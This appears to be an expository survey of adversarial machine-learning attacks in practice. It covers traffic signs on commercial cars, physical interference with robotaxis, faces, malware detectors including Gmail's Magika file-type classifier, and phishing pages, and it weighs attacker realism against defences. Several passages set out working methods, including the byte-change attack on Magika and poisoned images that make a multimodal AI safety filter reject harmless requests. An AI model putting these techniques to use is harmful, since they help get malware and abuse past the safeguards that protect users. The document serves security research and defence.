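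### Tests on commercial cars

Most tests of altered signs used academic models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three published sticker attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. These were transfer attacks, built on two publicly available types of sign detector and then tried on the cars. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed limit signs (one did both). With five pairs of car and sign and two types of detector, there were ten combinations to test for each attack.

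The researchers drove each car towards the sign at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in sunny weather, three times per combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the driver the sign when it should have.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Successful combinations on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

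Both successes were against the same car's stop sign detection, and both worked in all three runs. The other 28 combinations failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Three runs are too few to say much about any single combination, because an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. The overall pattern is much harder to explain by luck. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because the original researchers had not published their code. On academic models, the rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better.

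One likely reason for the failures is that many cars keep a sign in memory. Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it.

This makes hiding a sign much harder. Suppose a car has ten chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and the stickers have an independent 90% chance of preventing each detection. The sign stays hidden for the whole approach only 0.9^10, or 35%, of the time. The same memory makes it easier to fake a sign. If the car has a 10% chance of detecting the fake each time, it will register it at least once on 65% of approaches. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from between about 50% and 90% on earlier measures to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker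 had full knowledge of the model. The flickering that Evtimov and colleagues saw on video would make a hiding attack fail in this way.

However, memory cannot explain all of these results, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed had it. Differences between the cars' own models and the substitute models probably matter a lot too.

### T-shirts, cones and eggs

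People have found much easier ways to interfere with driverless cars. Gilmer and colleagues noted in 2018 that shops sold shirts printed with road signs. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) records that Jason Carr, who makes online videos, got Waymo's cars to stop by wearing a stop sign shirt. According to Carscoops, this worked even from the pavement, though less reliably at night. Carr thought the car might be mistaking him for a construction worker holding up a sign.

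In 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel used traffic cones to disable driverless cars in San Francisco, in protest against companies testing them there. KQED reported dozens of incidents over a few months and said that a car would stay frozen until someone came to remove the cone. Cruise, one of the two main operators, told Fortune (2023) that the protests had little impact on its fleet.

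*Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf, December 2026) reported that police had linked one man to about 30 incidents since Waymo began service in Denver in September. He blocks the cars with traffic cones and his own car, and throws eggs at them. Cones can hold a Waymo car in place because it treats them as marking areas it must not enter, according to *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026). Waymo put the cost at around $2,000. A spokesperson for the district attorney said that, because there was no damage, the office did not believe a crime had been committed, although officials were still investigating.

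An attacker can sometimes stop a driverless car just by standing in front of it. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes two men who did this in San Francisco while they asked the passenger for her phone number.

Only the shirt causes a recognition error. A car that identifies every cone and pedestrian perfectly will still stop for them, because its designers want it to. Gilmer and colleagues wrote that if an attacker can achieve their goal without causing a labelling error, adversarial examples may be the wrong way to think about that system's security.

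These incidents are weak evidence about attackers who want a crash, since the people involved mostly seem to have wanted the cars to stop. News reports also cover only interference that somebody noticed, so a subtle attack on a sign could go unrecorded. However, the results on commercial cars suggest that such an attack would be difficult.

### Licence plates and cheques

Mikhailov and Trusov suggested that a driver could alter a licence plate so that traffic cameras misread it. The driver has some reason to be subtle, because a police officer who stops the car for something else may look at the plate. But a person who looks at a subtly altered plate will read the correct number, and people can review the camera's photographs. Anyone who receives a ticket by mistake can also challenge it in court.

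Gilmer and colleagues therefore thought the driver would prefer something that also defeats human reviewers. Some companies sell clear sprays intended to make the plate overexposed in photographs. A retractable cover or fake mud could also hide the number, and mud on a car is not especially suspicious. All of these change the photograph far more than a pixel limit would allow.

Papernot and colleagues suggested altering a cheque so that a neural network reads a larger amount than the one written on it. This attack has a similar problem, because the cash machine keeps an image of the cheque. If a bank employee looks at the image and sees the smaller amount, the bank will reverse the payment sooner than it would for a traditional forgery, which fools the employee too. Traditional forgery may therefore be the better choice, and criminals already know how to do it.

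In both stories, a person may check the machine's answer later. An invisible change then puts the attacker at a disadvantage, because the person can still see the correct answer.

### Faces, with and without a guard

Face recognition comes closer to a case where appearance matters. Gilmer and colleagues imagined a group of people who are banned from an area and want to get any one member inside. Cameras compare every face with a list of banned people. The guards would not recognise the banned people themselves, but they watch for suspicious behaviour and make sure that visitors keep their faces uncovered.

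The group can choose which member to send and how to disguise them, as long as the result looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. A guard who has never seen the person cannot tell how much the disguise has changed them, so the input can differ from the original face by any amount, provided it does not look suspicious. If there are no guards, the attacker can hold up anything.

The problem is different when the attacker has to pass for a particular person who is allowed to enter. Sharif and colleagues designed glasses that made a face recognition system identify the wearer as someone else. A guard at the checkpoint might compare the visitor with the photograph that the system matched. Glasses that fool only the system would then fail, while a good prosthetic disguise could fool both the system and the guard. If the guard doesn't compare them, the glasses only need to look like something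 a person might wear.

Someone who wants acquaintances, but not a camera, to recognise them would have a better reason to keep the change small. Even so, they could often wear glasses or make-up, and either can change some pixels by a large amount.

### The test set attack

Gilmer and colleagues called it a "test set attack" when an attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. If this would serve the attacker's purpose, a defence has to be judged partly on its error rate on such inputs. Every defence they surveyed made some errors on ordinary test images, and they cited 11 papers whose defences increased that error rate.

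If a model misclassifies a share e of ordinary images, the chance of at least one error in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − e)^n

On CIFAR-10, the best robust model on the L-infinity leaderboard misclassifies 6.4% of ordinary images, and the best undefended model misclassifies 0.5%. If a service blocks users after three attempts, an attacker who submits ordinary images succeeds 18% of the time against the robust model and 1.5% of the time against the undefended one.

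Evtimov and colleagues recommended lockouts of this kind because attackers in their investigations seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew the model's parameters. A lockout does not help if the attacker has a copy of the model and can search for a working attack in private.

The attack also needs no technical skill. Gilmer and colleagues collected Twitter examples of people fooling *Not Hotdog*, a phone app that decides whether a picture contains a hot dog. The successful pictures included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

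The test set attack is seriously limited because the attacker cannot choose which input the model gets wrong. It works for someone who only wants to embarrass an app's developer, but not for someone who needs a filter to accept one particular photograph, unless the model already misclassifies that photograph.

### Goodfellow's disagreement

The rest of the team expected a model to be easier to attack if it makes mistakes on a larger share of possible inputs. Goodfellow objected, in a separate subsection of the paper, that the number of errors usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find, repeat and transfer them. His example was the fast gradient sign method, which lets an attacker go straight to an error from almost any starting image.

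An earlier result by Gilmer and others supports part of this argument. They trained models on an artificial dataset with many dimensions, and an attacker could reliably find errors even when the models made fewer than one error per 100 million random inputs. But they drew a different lesson, that the only way to make neural networks trained on that dataset more resistant to small L2 changes was to reduce ordinary errors, because the networks were already almost as resistant as their error rates allowed. Nobody had shown that a relationship this tight holds for photographs.

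Each argument seems right for some attackers. An attacker who knows nothing about the model and has only a few attempts has to rely on luck, so the ordinary error rate matters a great deal. A low error rate offers little protection against an attacker who has the model's parameters, because they can compute an error for the exact image they need.

Goodfellow advised estimating the conditions a model will face. He thought it was usually too optimistic to assume that no attacker is present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. In a comparison he had made with Kannan and Kurakin, one adversarially trained model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers who stayed within the pixel limit were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another defended model was not the best choice at any level of attack.

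### A possible case for invisible changes

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues left open the possibility that someone would find a realistic attack that required invisible changes. The strongest candidate so far is probably the one in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026). It concerns the safety filters that some services place in front of a model that accepts pictures and text. These filters reject a request if its picture or text appears to break the rules.

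Here, the attacker wants the filter to reject harmless material, perhaps to damage a competitor's service, whereas attackers usually want prohibited material to get through. The attacker alters an innocent picture, such as a landscape or a pet, so that the filter's internal representation of it resembles that of prohibited pictures, and then posts it online. Other people download it and use it in their own requests, which the filter rejects. They lose patience with the service, or its owner turns the filter off.

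Unlike the audience for a pirated boxing match, the people who spread the picture are not on the attacker's side, and they won't use it if it looks damaged or strange. Shi and colleagues therefore required the change to be imperceptible, and used L-infinity limits of 8/255 and 16/255.

They tested four filters with simulated user requests that they had not used to prepare the attack. The filters rejected 70% to 81% of the requests at the lower limit and 76% to 86% at the higher limit. Against one filter, compressing the images as JPEGs, as many websites do, reduced the attack's success rate only from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing them reduced it to 61.4%.

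The attacker needs the filter's parameters, which is realistic if the service uses a published model. Pictures made for one filter worked on another less than 4% of the time. Shi and colleagues see this as an advantage to a competitor, whose own filter would be unaffected. It also means the attacker has to know which filter the service uses, and the owner could probably defeat the existing pictures by switching filters.

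This attacker has a better reason for stealth than the person at the stop sign, but the standard rules still don't quite fit. Those rules give the attacker a random image, whereas this attacker chooses it, and the people who download it normally have no original to compare it with. Many users would accept a photograph with unusual colours, film grain or a decorative border, though any of these can exceed the limit. The picture has to look normal and be worth using, which is closer to Gilmer and colleagues' rule about non-suspicious inputs. The same is true of the altered meeting recording that passes for one made in an echoing room.

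An attacker could also try the test set attack by finding and posting unaltered, harmless pictures that the filter already rejects. Finding them might take a long time if the filter is accurate, but one picture can circulate in thousands of copies. These pictures might depend more on the text that users add, which the attacker cannot control.

The pixel limit is still more useful here than in the earlier cases. Resistance to small changes would not help a car see a stop sign with a bag over it, but a filter that resisted every change up to 16/255 would stop the attack that Shi and colleagues built and force the attacker to find another method.

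### Small budgets in 2026

Researchers still use the older stories to motivate small limits. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, describe a detector that refuses suspicious images instead of trying to classify them correctly. They give three uses for it: traffic signs with stickers, prohibited images altered to get past a moderation filter, and faces at an access gate. In all three, they assume the attacker keeps the change within an L2 limit that the defender chooses and announces.

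This limit is a poor match for stickers. Suppose a sticker covers 100 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10-sized image and changes each pixel's three colour values by 0.5. The L2 distance is √(300 × 0.25), or about 8.7, which is far above 0.5, one of the limits that Zhang and colleagues test on CIFAR-10.

In the moderation story, the altered picture has to stay recognisable. Cropping, borders and photo filters are not small changes, but they all keep it recognisable. Gilmer and colleagues had considered two versions of this case. Someone who wants to harass a particular person has to keep that person recognisable, while someone who wants to post anything offensive can try a different picture whenever the site blocks one. Neither has a reason to stay within an L2 limit, although a site that bans users after one prohibited upload would make repeated attempts harder.

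Zhang and colleagues say they make no claim about attackers who exceed the limit. They guarantee that the detector refuses every successful attack within the limit, whatever the method, if they have a valid bound on how quickly the classifier's output can change. For ordinary networks they have to estimate this bound, and can then prove the result for only some of the attacks that the detector refuses.

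The detector also refuses unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.5, one version refused 93.6% of them when it protected an ordinary network and 32.2% when it protected an adversarially trained one. Zhang and colleagues consider some false alarms acceptable because the service can fall back on another procedure. A moderation service can pass the image to a human reviewer, an access gate can ask for a second form of identification, and a car can stop safely. But an attacker may want to trigger the fallback. The protesters in San Francisco wanted the cars to stop, and they would have another way to stop them if the cars stopped whenever their detectors refused an image.

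## Malware attachments and Gmail's file-type classifier

An attacker can set any pixel of a photograph to any value and still have a photograph, but changing bytes at random in a malicious program will usually break it. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes between feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that a model computes, and problem space, which contains the real objects, such as apps and PDFs. An attack in feature space only has to find a list of numbers that the model gets wrong, while an attack in problem space has to produce a file that yields such a list and still opens and runs.

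### A changed file still has to run

DREBIN, a malware detector for Android phones, reduces an app to a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests a certain permission or contains a certain web address. It then adds up the weights of the features present, much as early spam filters did. An attacker who knows the weights can see which features would make an app look innocent, but has no general way to turn a list of features back into an app. Code that adds one feature usually adds others, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. If x is the original list, δ the change the attacker wants and η the side effects, the altered app has the features x + δ + η.

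Suppose a malicious app scores 1.5 and the detector flags anything above 0. The attacker copies code from a harmless app to gain a feature with a weight of −1.0. The code also needs a permission with a weight of +0.4 and contains a web address with a weight of −0.1, so the score falls by only 0.7. After two such pieces of code, the score is still 0.1, so the attacker needs a third, though two would have been enough without the side effects.

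Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that the designer of such an attack should specify. The table compares a standard attack on photographs with their attack on Android apps.

| Constraint | Photographs | Android apps |
|---|---|---|
| Changes available | Any pixel, to any whole number from 0 to 255 | Adding code, never removing it |
| What must stay the same | The picture's category, protected by a limit on the total change | What the app does when it runs |
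| What a person must find plausible | A change too small to notice, protected by the same limit | An app made of real code that installs and starts |
| Automatic clean-up the change must survive | None considered | Removal of unused code and similar checks |

For photographs, a single limit on the distance between the original and the altered version preserves both the category and the appearance. Such a limit wouldn't work for an app, because changing one byte can stop a program from working, while adding a thousand lines that never run makes no difference to the user.

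In the Android attack, the researchers copied code from innocent apps into malicious ones so that it would never run. They knew everything about the detector, DREBIN. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 and attacked every malicious test app that DREBIN had caught. Excluding apps that crashed the researchers' software, every altered app got past DREBIN. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds.

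The attack worked equally well against Sec-SVM, a version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The attacker had to add more features, but one piece of copied code can supply many, and the altered apps had similar overall statistics whether the target was DREBIN or Sec-SVM. Counting changed features therefore overstated the protection. Sec-SVM was also worse at catching unaltered malware, detecting 4,108 of 5,952 malicious test apps, compared with 5,330 for the original DREBIN.

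Feature space is still useful for ruling out attacks. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that if no permitted change to the features would fool the model, no real file can fool it either. The reverse does not hold, because a list of numbers that fools the model may not correspond to any working file.

### Earlier attacks on PDF and Windows detectors

Attackers of PDF detectors had already met some of these constraints. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, an online service that scores PDFs for signs of malware, by adding content that PDF readers ignore. Although they could alter only about a third of its features, they reduced its median score on 100 malicious files from almost 100% to about 33%. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) relied mainly on a detector's scores. Their program made random changes to a malicious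 PDF, ran each version in an isolated virtual machine to check that it still misbehaved, and kept the most promising versions for further changes. It disguised all 500 test files from an open-source copy of PDFrate and from Hidost, a detector designed to resist evasion. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, notes that this method is very demanding because it needs many queries and must run the altered files.

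Attacks using Windows programs often targeted MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) presents a gradient attack that evades MalConv with few changes and keeps the program working. According to *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019), 52 of 60 malicious programs got past MalConv after changes to the DOS header alone, a part of the file left over from an older operating system. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) describes how, in July 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber got malware past Cylance's commercial neural-network antivirus by adding certain text to it. The reported success rate was about 85%, but Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. Cylance released a patch within three days, though CERT thought the features it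 had left in place "almost certainly" left enough room for further attacks.

### How Gmail routed attachments

These attacks all targeted the model that decides whether a file is malicious. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues attacked an earlier step in Gmail's process. Gmail first runs a quick check for signatures of known malware. If that finds nothing, a classifier identifies the file's type, and Gmail sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. Gmail does this because it scans hundreds of billions of attachments a week, and running every specialised scanner on all of them would take too much computation.

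Magika, a neural network that fits in one megabyte, was one of the classifiers that routed attachments to scanners. According to *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024), Google built it because a file's name can give the wrong type and older tools depend on hand-written patterns that break easily. One such tool failed to recognise a line of JavaScript until someone deleted the spaces around an equals sign. Google trained Magika on 24 million files of 113 types. Its average F1 score, which reflects both missed files and wrong matches, was 99%, while the best older tool reached 88% even on the types it supported. Google estimated that Magika sent several million files a day to Microsoft Office malware scanners that would not otherwise have scanned them.

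Magika therefore improved security against attackers who ignored it, but it also gave others a new target. Someone with a malicious PDF no longer had to fool the PDF scanner. If they got Magika to label the file as a Windows program, Gmail could send it to a scanner for a different kind of malware. Fratantonio and colleagues had warned that attackers might exploit the public model in this way, and that making it resistant would take significant work. Gmail used Magika alongside other file-type tools.

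Google had published Magika's parameters. Nasr and colleagues guessed that Gmail used the same ones, and confirmed it by sending sample files through Gmail and comparing its behaviour with the public model's. Any attacker could therefore have had white-box access to Gmail's classifier.

Magika also reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Its designers chose a fixed amount so that large files would take no longer to classify than small ones. In a file of ten million bytes, Magika skips more than 99.98% of the content, and the attacker knows which bytes it reads.

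### Five bytes, or thirteen in a working file

For the main experiment, Nasr and colleagues took ten files of each of the 113 types, 1,130 in all, and adapted an attack designed for language models. A byte is a whole number, so an attacker cannot move it a tiny distance along the gradient. The attack instead uses the gradient to find the bytes that matter most, tries replacements for them, keeps the one that most increases the classifier's error, and repeats.

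The first test did not require the altered files to still open. Changing fewer than three bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify more than half of the files. Changing five was enough for 90%, and changing ten was enough for nearly all.

Changing only five bytes in a file several megabytes long looks remarkable mainly because Magika reads so little of the file. Those five bytes are 0.33% of what it reads. Nasr and colleagues say this is in line with attacks on other models, which typically change between 0.1% and 1% of the input.

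An L-infinity limit would make little sense for these changes. Bytes 65 and 66 stand for "A" and "B", but replacing 65 with 66 can break a file just as surely as replacing it with 200. Magika also encodes bytes so that any two different values are equally far apart. Nasr and colleagues therefore count the bytes changed, which is the L0 distance.

The test files came from Magika's own test set. When its designers collected files from VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, they left out any that an antivirus engine flagged. Magika doesn't look for malicious behaviour, so leaving them out probably had little effect on the result. However, the 90% is how often Magika gave a wrong label, not how often malware reached inboxes. Some wrong labels might not help the attacker, for example if Magika mistakes one Office format for another and the same scanner handles both.

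The second test required the altered files to remain valid. An operating system must recognise a file's type to choose a program to open it, and that program requires a certain structure. A PDF, for instance, normally has to begin with a marker identifying it as a PDF, and other formats record the sizes and positions of their parts. If the attack damages any of this, the file may fool Magika, but the victim cannot open it.

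Most formats contain comments, names and descriptive text that an attacker can change without affecting how the file works. Nasr and colleagues changed only bytes of this kind in seven common formats: PDF, ZIP, DOCX, XLSX, PNG, JavaScript and ELF (the format of Linux programs). This restriction made the attack only slightly harder. With 13 changed bytes, it succeeded at least 90% of the time on every format, and with more changes it always succeeded. Office files needed the most changes.

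The researchers checked that the malicious behaviour survived the changes for the files in their Gmail demonstration, but did not check this thoroughly across all seven formats. For the other files, the evidence is that the changes were confined to parts of the file that should not affect its behaviour.

### One PDF sent through Gmail

To test the whole system, Nasr and colleagues sent one malicious PDF between two accounts that they controlled, with advance permission from the Gmail team. Gmail delivered it. The result depended on several choices:

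- They picked a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already failed to detect, so that the first check for known signatures would not catch it.
- They removed the ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that ending straight to the PDF scanner, whatever Magika's answer.
- They also altered the file to fool traditional file-type tools.

A file without an extension is less useful to an attacker. The PDF still opened correctly on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the victim to rename it, which would probably make some people suspicious.

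The demonstration shows that a malicious file could pass through Gmail under these conditions, but not how often that would happen. Nasr and colleagues also don't report a result for the same PDF, without its ending, before they changed the bytes. Without that comparison, it is hard to be sure how much of the success was due to fooling Magika, especially since other scanners had missed the file.

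### What a count of bytes measures

Nasr and colleagues argue that the usual reasons for limiting changes to a photograph, keeping its label correct and avoiding suspicion, do not apply to malware. Whether a file is malicious depends only on what it does, so it remains malicious after 1,000 bytes are changed if it still works. Making 100 changes is also not necessarily more visible than making ten, since visitors to a web page see the same page however much someone rewrites a hidden comment in its code. Malware authors already produce versions of the same program that have almost nothing in common byte for byte.

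Nasr and colleagues report the number of changed bytes anyway, as a measure of the attack's difficulty. If an attack needs to change only a few bytes, the model is very fragile, and a defence that forces the attacker to change more has probably made the attack harder. The count also lets them compare defences.

However, having to change more bytes mostly makes the attack harder for the search program, not for the attacker. The researchers found that an attacker can make room for more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes near the start of a file in most common binary formats. Filling in 50 of those bytes is then about as easy as filling in 13. Sec-SVM had the same weakness, since it required more changes to the features without making the attack noticeably harder. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the byte count does not fully represent real effort, and that a motivated attacker could change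 more bytes.

### Substitute models

After Nasr and colleagues reported the problem, the obvious remedy was for Google to stop using the published parameters in Gmail and train a private version, leaving the old one public. Attackers would then have to rely on transfer attacks from substitute models.

An earlier experiment on Gmail suggests caution about how much protection this gives. Xu and colleagues reported in their conference talk that, of 500 PDFs they had disguised to evade Hidost, 387 also evaded PDFrate but only three got past Gmail's scanner at the time. When they targeted Gmail's scanner directly, 179 of 380 files got through. The low transfer rate from Hidost was therefore a poor measure of how hard Gmail was to evade.

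Nasr and colleagues first tried the simplest version of the remedy, retraining the same network from a different random starting point. Attacks that changed ten bytes and were built on one such network fooled another only 35% of the time, compared with about 90% or more when the attacker had the target network's parameters.

An attacker can recover much of the difference by training several substitutes and looking for changes that fool all of them. Such changes are less likely to depend on an accident of one network's training and more likely to exploit something the substitutes all learned from similar data, which the private network probably learned too. Even one extra substitute helped considerably, and with more of them the attack succeeded nearly as often as a direct one. The attacker needs computing power and similar training data. Nasr and colleagues obtained such data by gathering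 20 million files from GitHub and VirusTotal, the same sources Magika's designers used.

Giving the private network a different design made transfer attacks harder, but using substitutes with varied designs again recovered some of the attacks' lost success. The private network reads three slices of the file, and the researchers also tried shifting these slices by up to a few hundred bytes and keeping the new positions secret. This worked well against an attacker with one substitute, but attacks using up to 4,096 substitutes that read different positions succeeded more than 90% of the time. An attacker could reduce the work by submitting test files with shifted contents and using the answers to narrow down the positions.

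Google could also have changed the public model. Nasr and colleagues trained it further so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the private model's, which made attacks built on the public model less likely to work on the private one. The extra training hardly affected the public model's accuracy, but attackers who knew about the method could produce many models in the same way and attack them together.

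Adversarial training had a more obvious drawback. The researchers trained private models on files with up to 5, 10 or 15 altered bytes. The models became more robust to small changes, but attack success rates began to approach 100% once an attacker changed more bytes than the training had covered. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% with the 10-byte version and to below 90% with the 15-byte version. If Gmail's files resembled the test set, a two-point drop would add two billion wrong labels per 100 billion files.

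Šrndić and Laskov had found a similar problem with PDFrate. Its designers had proposed adding examples of an expected attack to the training data. This worked when the attack was exactly the expected one, but against other attacks the detector's accuracy fell below 10%.

### A secret key

Pierazzi and colleagues gave their Android attacker complete knowledge because of Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The principle allows one secret, a key, which should be impractical to guess and easy to replace. The hidden slice positions did not meet this standard because there were few enough possibilities for an attacker to cover them with substitutes.

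The defence that Google adopted uses a secret encryption key. Before a file's 1,536 bytes reach the private network, a program divides them into 96 blocks of 16 and scrambles each block with part of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used encryption method. The network is trained on files scrambled with the same key. Nasr and colleagues released code for the defence, and an attacker may know the whole procedure, but without the key the attacker can only train substitutes that use other keys.

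Replacing each byte value with another from a secret table would probably not be enough. Magika treats byte values as labels with no order, so a network trained on the replaced labels could learn the same rule as before and be fooled by the same changes to the original file. AES also mixes the bytes within each 16-byte block. In a standard round, changing one byte alters four, in a way that depends on the key. A change that pushes a substitute network towards the wrong answer may therefore affect the private network quite differently.

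AES normally repeats its scrambling for at least ten rounds, after which any change to a block alters all of it unpredictably, so a network could learn very little from the result. Nasr and colleagues found that accuracy fell significantly as they added rounds, so the deployed version uses only one. One round would be far too weak to protect a secret message, but this attacker sees only how the system responds to the file, not the scrambled bytes.

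The program also scrambles each block separately, so the same 16 bytes always produce the same result, and the network can still learn that a certain scrambled block at the start of a file usually means a PDF. When the researchers tried a mode of AES in which each block also depends on the ones before it, accuracy fell sharply. The single round of AES adds less than a microsecond per file.

To test the defence, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker 512 substitute networks with different keys, and the attacker searched for changes that fooled all of them. With 50 changed bytes, this attacker fooled the private network 20% of the time. This is a large improvement over retraining from a different starting point, where an attacker with a single substitute succeeded 35% of the time by changing ten bytes. This result applies to transfer attacks from models of the same family, and Nasr and colleagues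 do not claim that attacks built on unrelated models would fail.

The defence fails if an attacker changes many more bytes. Even random changes can then cause errors, and the researchers suspect that some of the successes at high byte counts were ordinary mistakes rather than transfers. Most formats have room for far more than 50 changes, so a determined attacker could exceed the 20% figure. An attacker who obtained the parameters and the key could also attack the network directly, as before.

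An attacker could also search for a file that evades the classifier by sending many through the live system. Even if each file had only a 20% chance of getting through, independent of the others, at least one of five would succeed 67% of the time. Attackers can check the results in their own accounts, as spammers do when testing a shared filter. Google can limit repeated attempts, but the key doesn't prevent them.

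If the key leaked, Google would have to train a new network, because one trained on files scrambled with the old key would be of little use with a new key. The original Magika took almost seven days to train on a single machine, so retraining would be inconvenient but manageable.

### No longer the weakest link

Nasr and colleagues aimed to make the classifier hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of Gmail's defences. Nobody has made a comparable model impossible to fool.

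Suppose that an attacker needs one hour to fool the classifier and 100 hours to fool the PDF scanner. A sensible attacker will target the classifier. If a new defence raises the time needed to fool the classifier to 150 hours, the attacker will target the PDF scanner instead, and the attack will take 100 hours rather than one. Raising the classifier's figure further, to 1,000 hours, would gain nothing, because fooling the scanner would still take 100. On this view, a defence can be worth having even if it fails a fifth of the time against a well-equipped attacker.

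The argument depends on how hard the other parts are to beat, which Nasr and colleagues did not measure. They expected the specialised scanners to be significantly harder to fool than Magika, which is plausible given that changing a few bytes was enough to fool Magika. But Xu and colleagues' success with 179 of 380 files shows that Gmail's malware scanning was also open to attack in 2016. The new defence clearly made the classifier harder to fool, but it is unknown whether the classifier is still the easiest part to attack.

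CERT gave similar advice after the Cylance case. It expected machine learning to remain open to manipulation and recommended that security companies keep using signatures, rules and other traditional methods alongside it. Gmail's rules about file extensions served as one such method in the demonstration, because the researchers had to remove a PDF's extension before the file could reach Magika.

Nasr and colleagues present the study partly as a reply to the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients, because the classifier's public parameters made a gradient attack on Gmail unusually practical. They report no case of a criminal using such an attack. Google deployed the new defence before they published, and the researchers say none of the attacks in the paper still works against Gmail.

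## Phishing pages and what attackers do in practice

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a 2022 position paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, argued that attackers mostly get past machine learning systems with simple tricks, and that security teams have therefore given the defences in research papers a low priority. Four of its six authors worked at technology or security companies. The idea came out of a research seminar in July 2022. According to the slides from a later talk by Apruzzese and colleagues, some participants from industry kept saying there that "Real attackers guess". Nasr and colleagues' Gmail study was partly a response to the claim in the paper's title.

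Much of the evidence concerns phishing pages, which imitate a company's website so that visitors type in their passwords or card details. The phisher writes the whole page and can change any of its code, wording or pictures. The deception is the payload, so the page must look enough like the real site for a visitor to trust it.

### Pages that confused a detector

Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. The keyword "evasion" produced two results and "adversarial machine learning" produced six. They then asked a cybersecurity company for records from its phishing detector.

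The detector combines several image classifiers for separate tasks, such as identifying the logo or finding text boxes. It gives every page a phishing score, and human analysts check the pages with inconclusive scores. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. Of those connected with the 40 websites that phishers imitated most, 9,174 had inconclusive scores.

Two of the researchers went through screenshots of these pages and asked whether each could be an adversarial example. They stopped when they had 100 that could, after about 4,600 pages. The rest were simply unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo. The researchers then worked out what had confused the detector in each of the 100:

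| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicate forms or a grid of images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one trick. Blurring, cropping, masking and stretching make it hard for software to read the text in a picture, and phishers have used them for decades. Many of these tricks would exceed any small limit on how much a pixel can change. Removing a black logo from a white page, for example, turns the logo's pixels from black to white, which is the largest change possible. Screenshots of all 100 pages are on the *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* website.

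This search would have missed some kinds of attack. The researchers judged the pages by eye, and a change of at most 8/255 per pixel value is hard to see in a screenshot. They also looked only at pages the detector was unsure about. If a phisher had computed an attack strong enough to make the detector confident that a page was innocent, that page would not have been in the sample.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be certain how the attackers made the 100 pages without asking them. They base their conclusion partly on the economic argument that a phisher has little reason to use anything more sophisticated if a blurred logo often works.

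### The visitor has to believe the page too

A phishing page that gets past the detector still fails if visitors recognise it as fake. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested whether 470 people could recognise such pages. They first trained their own detector, which caught 98% of phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate ones. They then altered phishing pages by adding a few small images at the bottom, inserting typing errors, making the password visible in its box, or adding a background picture, and kept versions that the detector missed. They also used 28 of the 100 real phishing pages from the security company's records.

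Each participant saw 15 screenshots, each for a different well-known brand, and judged which were legitimate. Seven were legitimate. For half of the participants, the other eight were ordinary phishing pages. The remaining participants instead saw four pages the researchers had altered and four of the real evasive pages. Everyone knew the test was about phishing, so they probably spotted more fakes than they would have in everyday life.

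Three of the four alterations fooled people about as well as ordinary phishing pages did. People noticed the fourth, typing errors, significantly more often, but they tended to overlook much larger visual changes, such as a new background.

Pixel distances would not have predicted this. A missing letter changes a small patch of the screen, while a new background can change most of it, so the L0 and L2 distances would usually be larger for the background. The L-infinity distance might be the same for both, because changing a single pixel from white to black is enough to reach the maximum.

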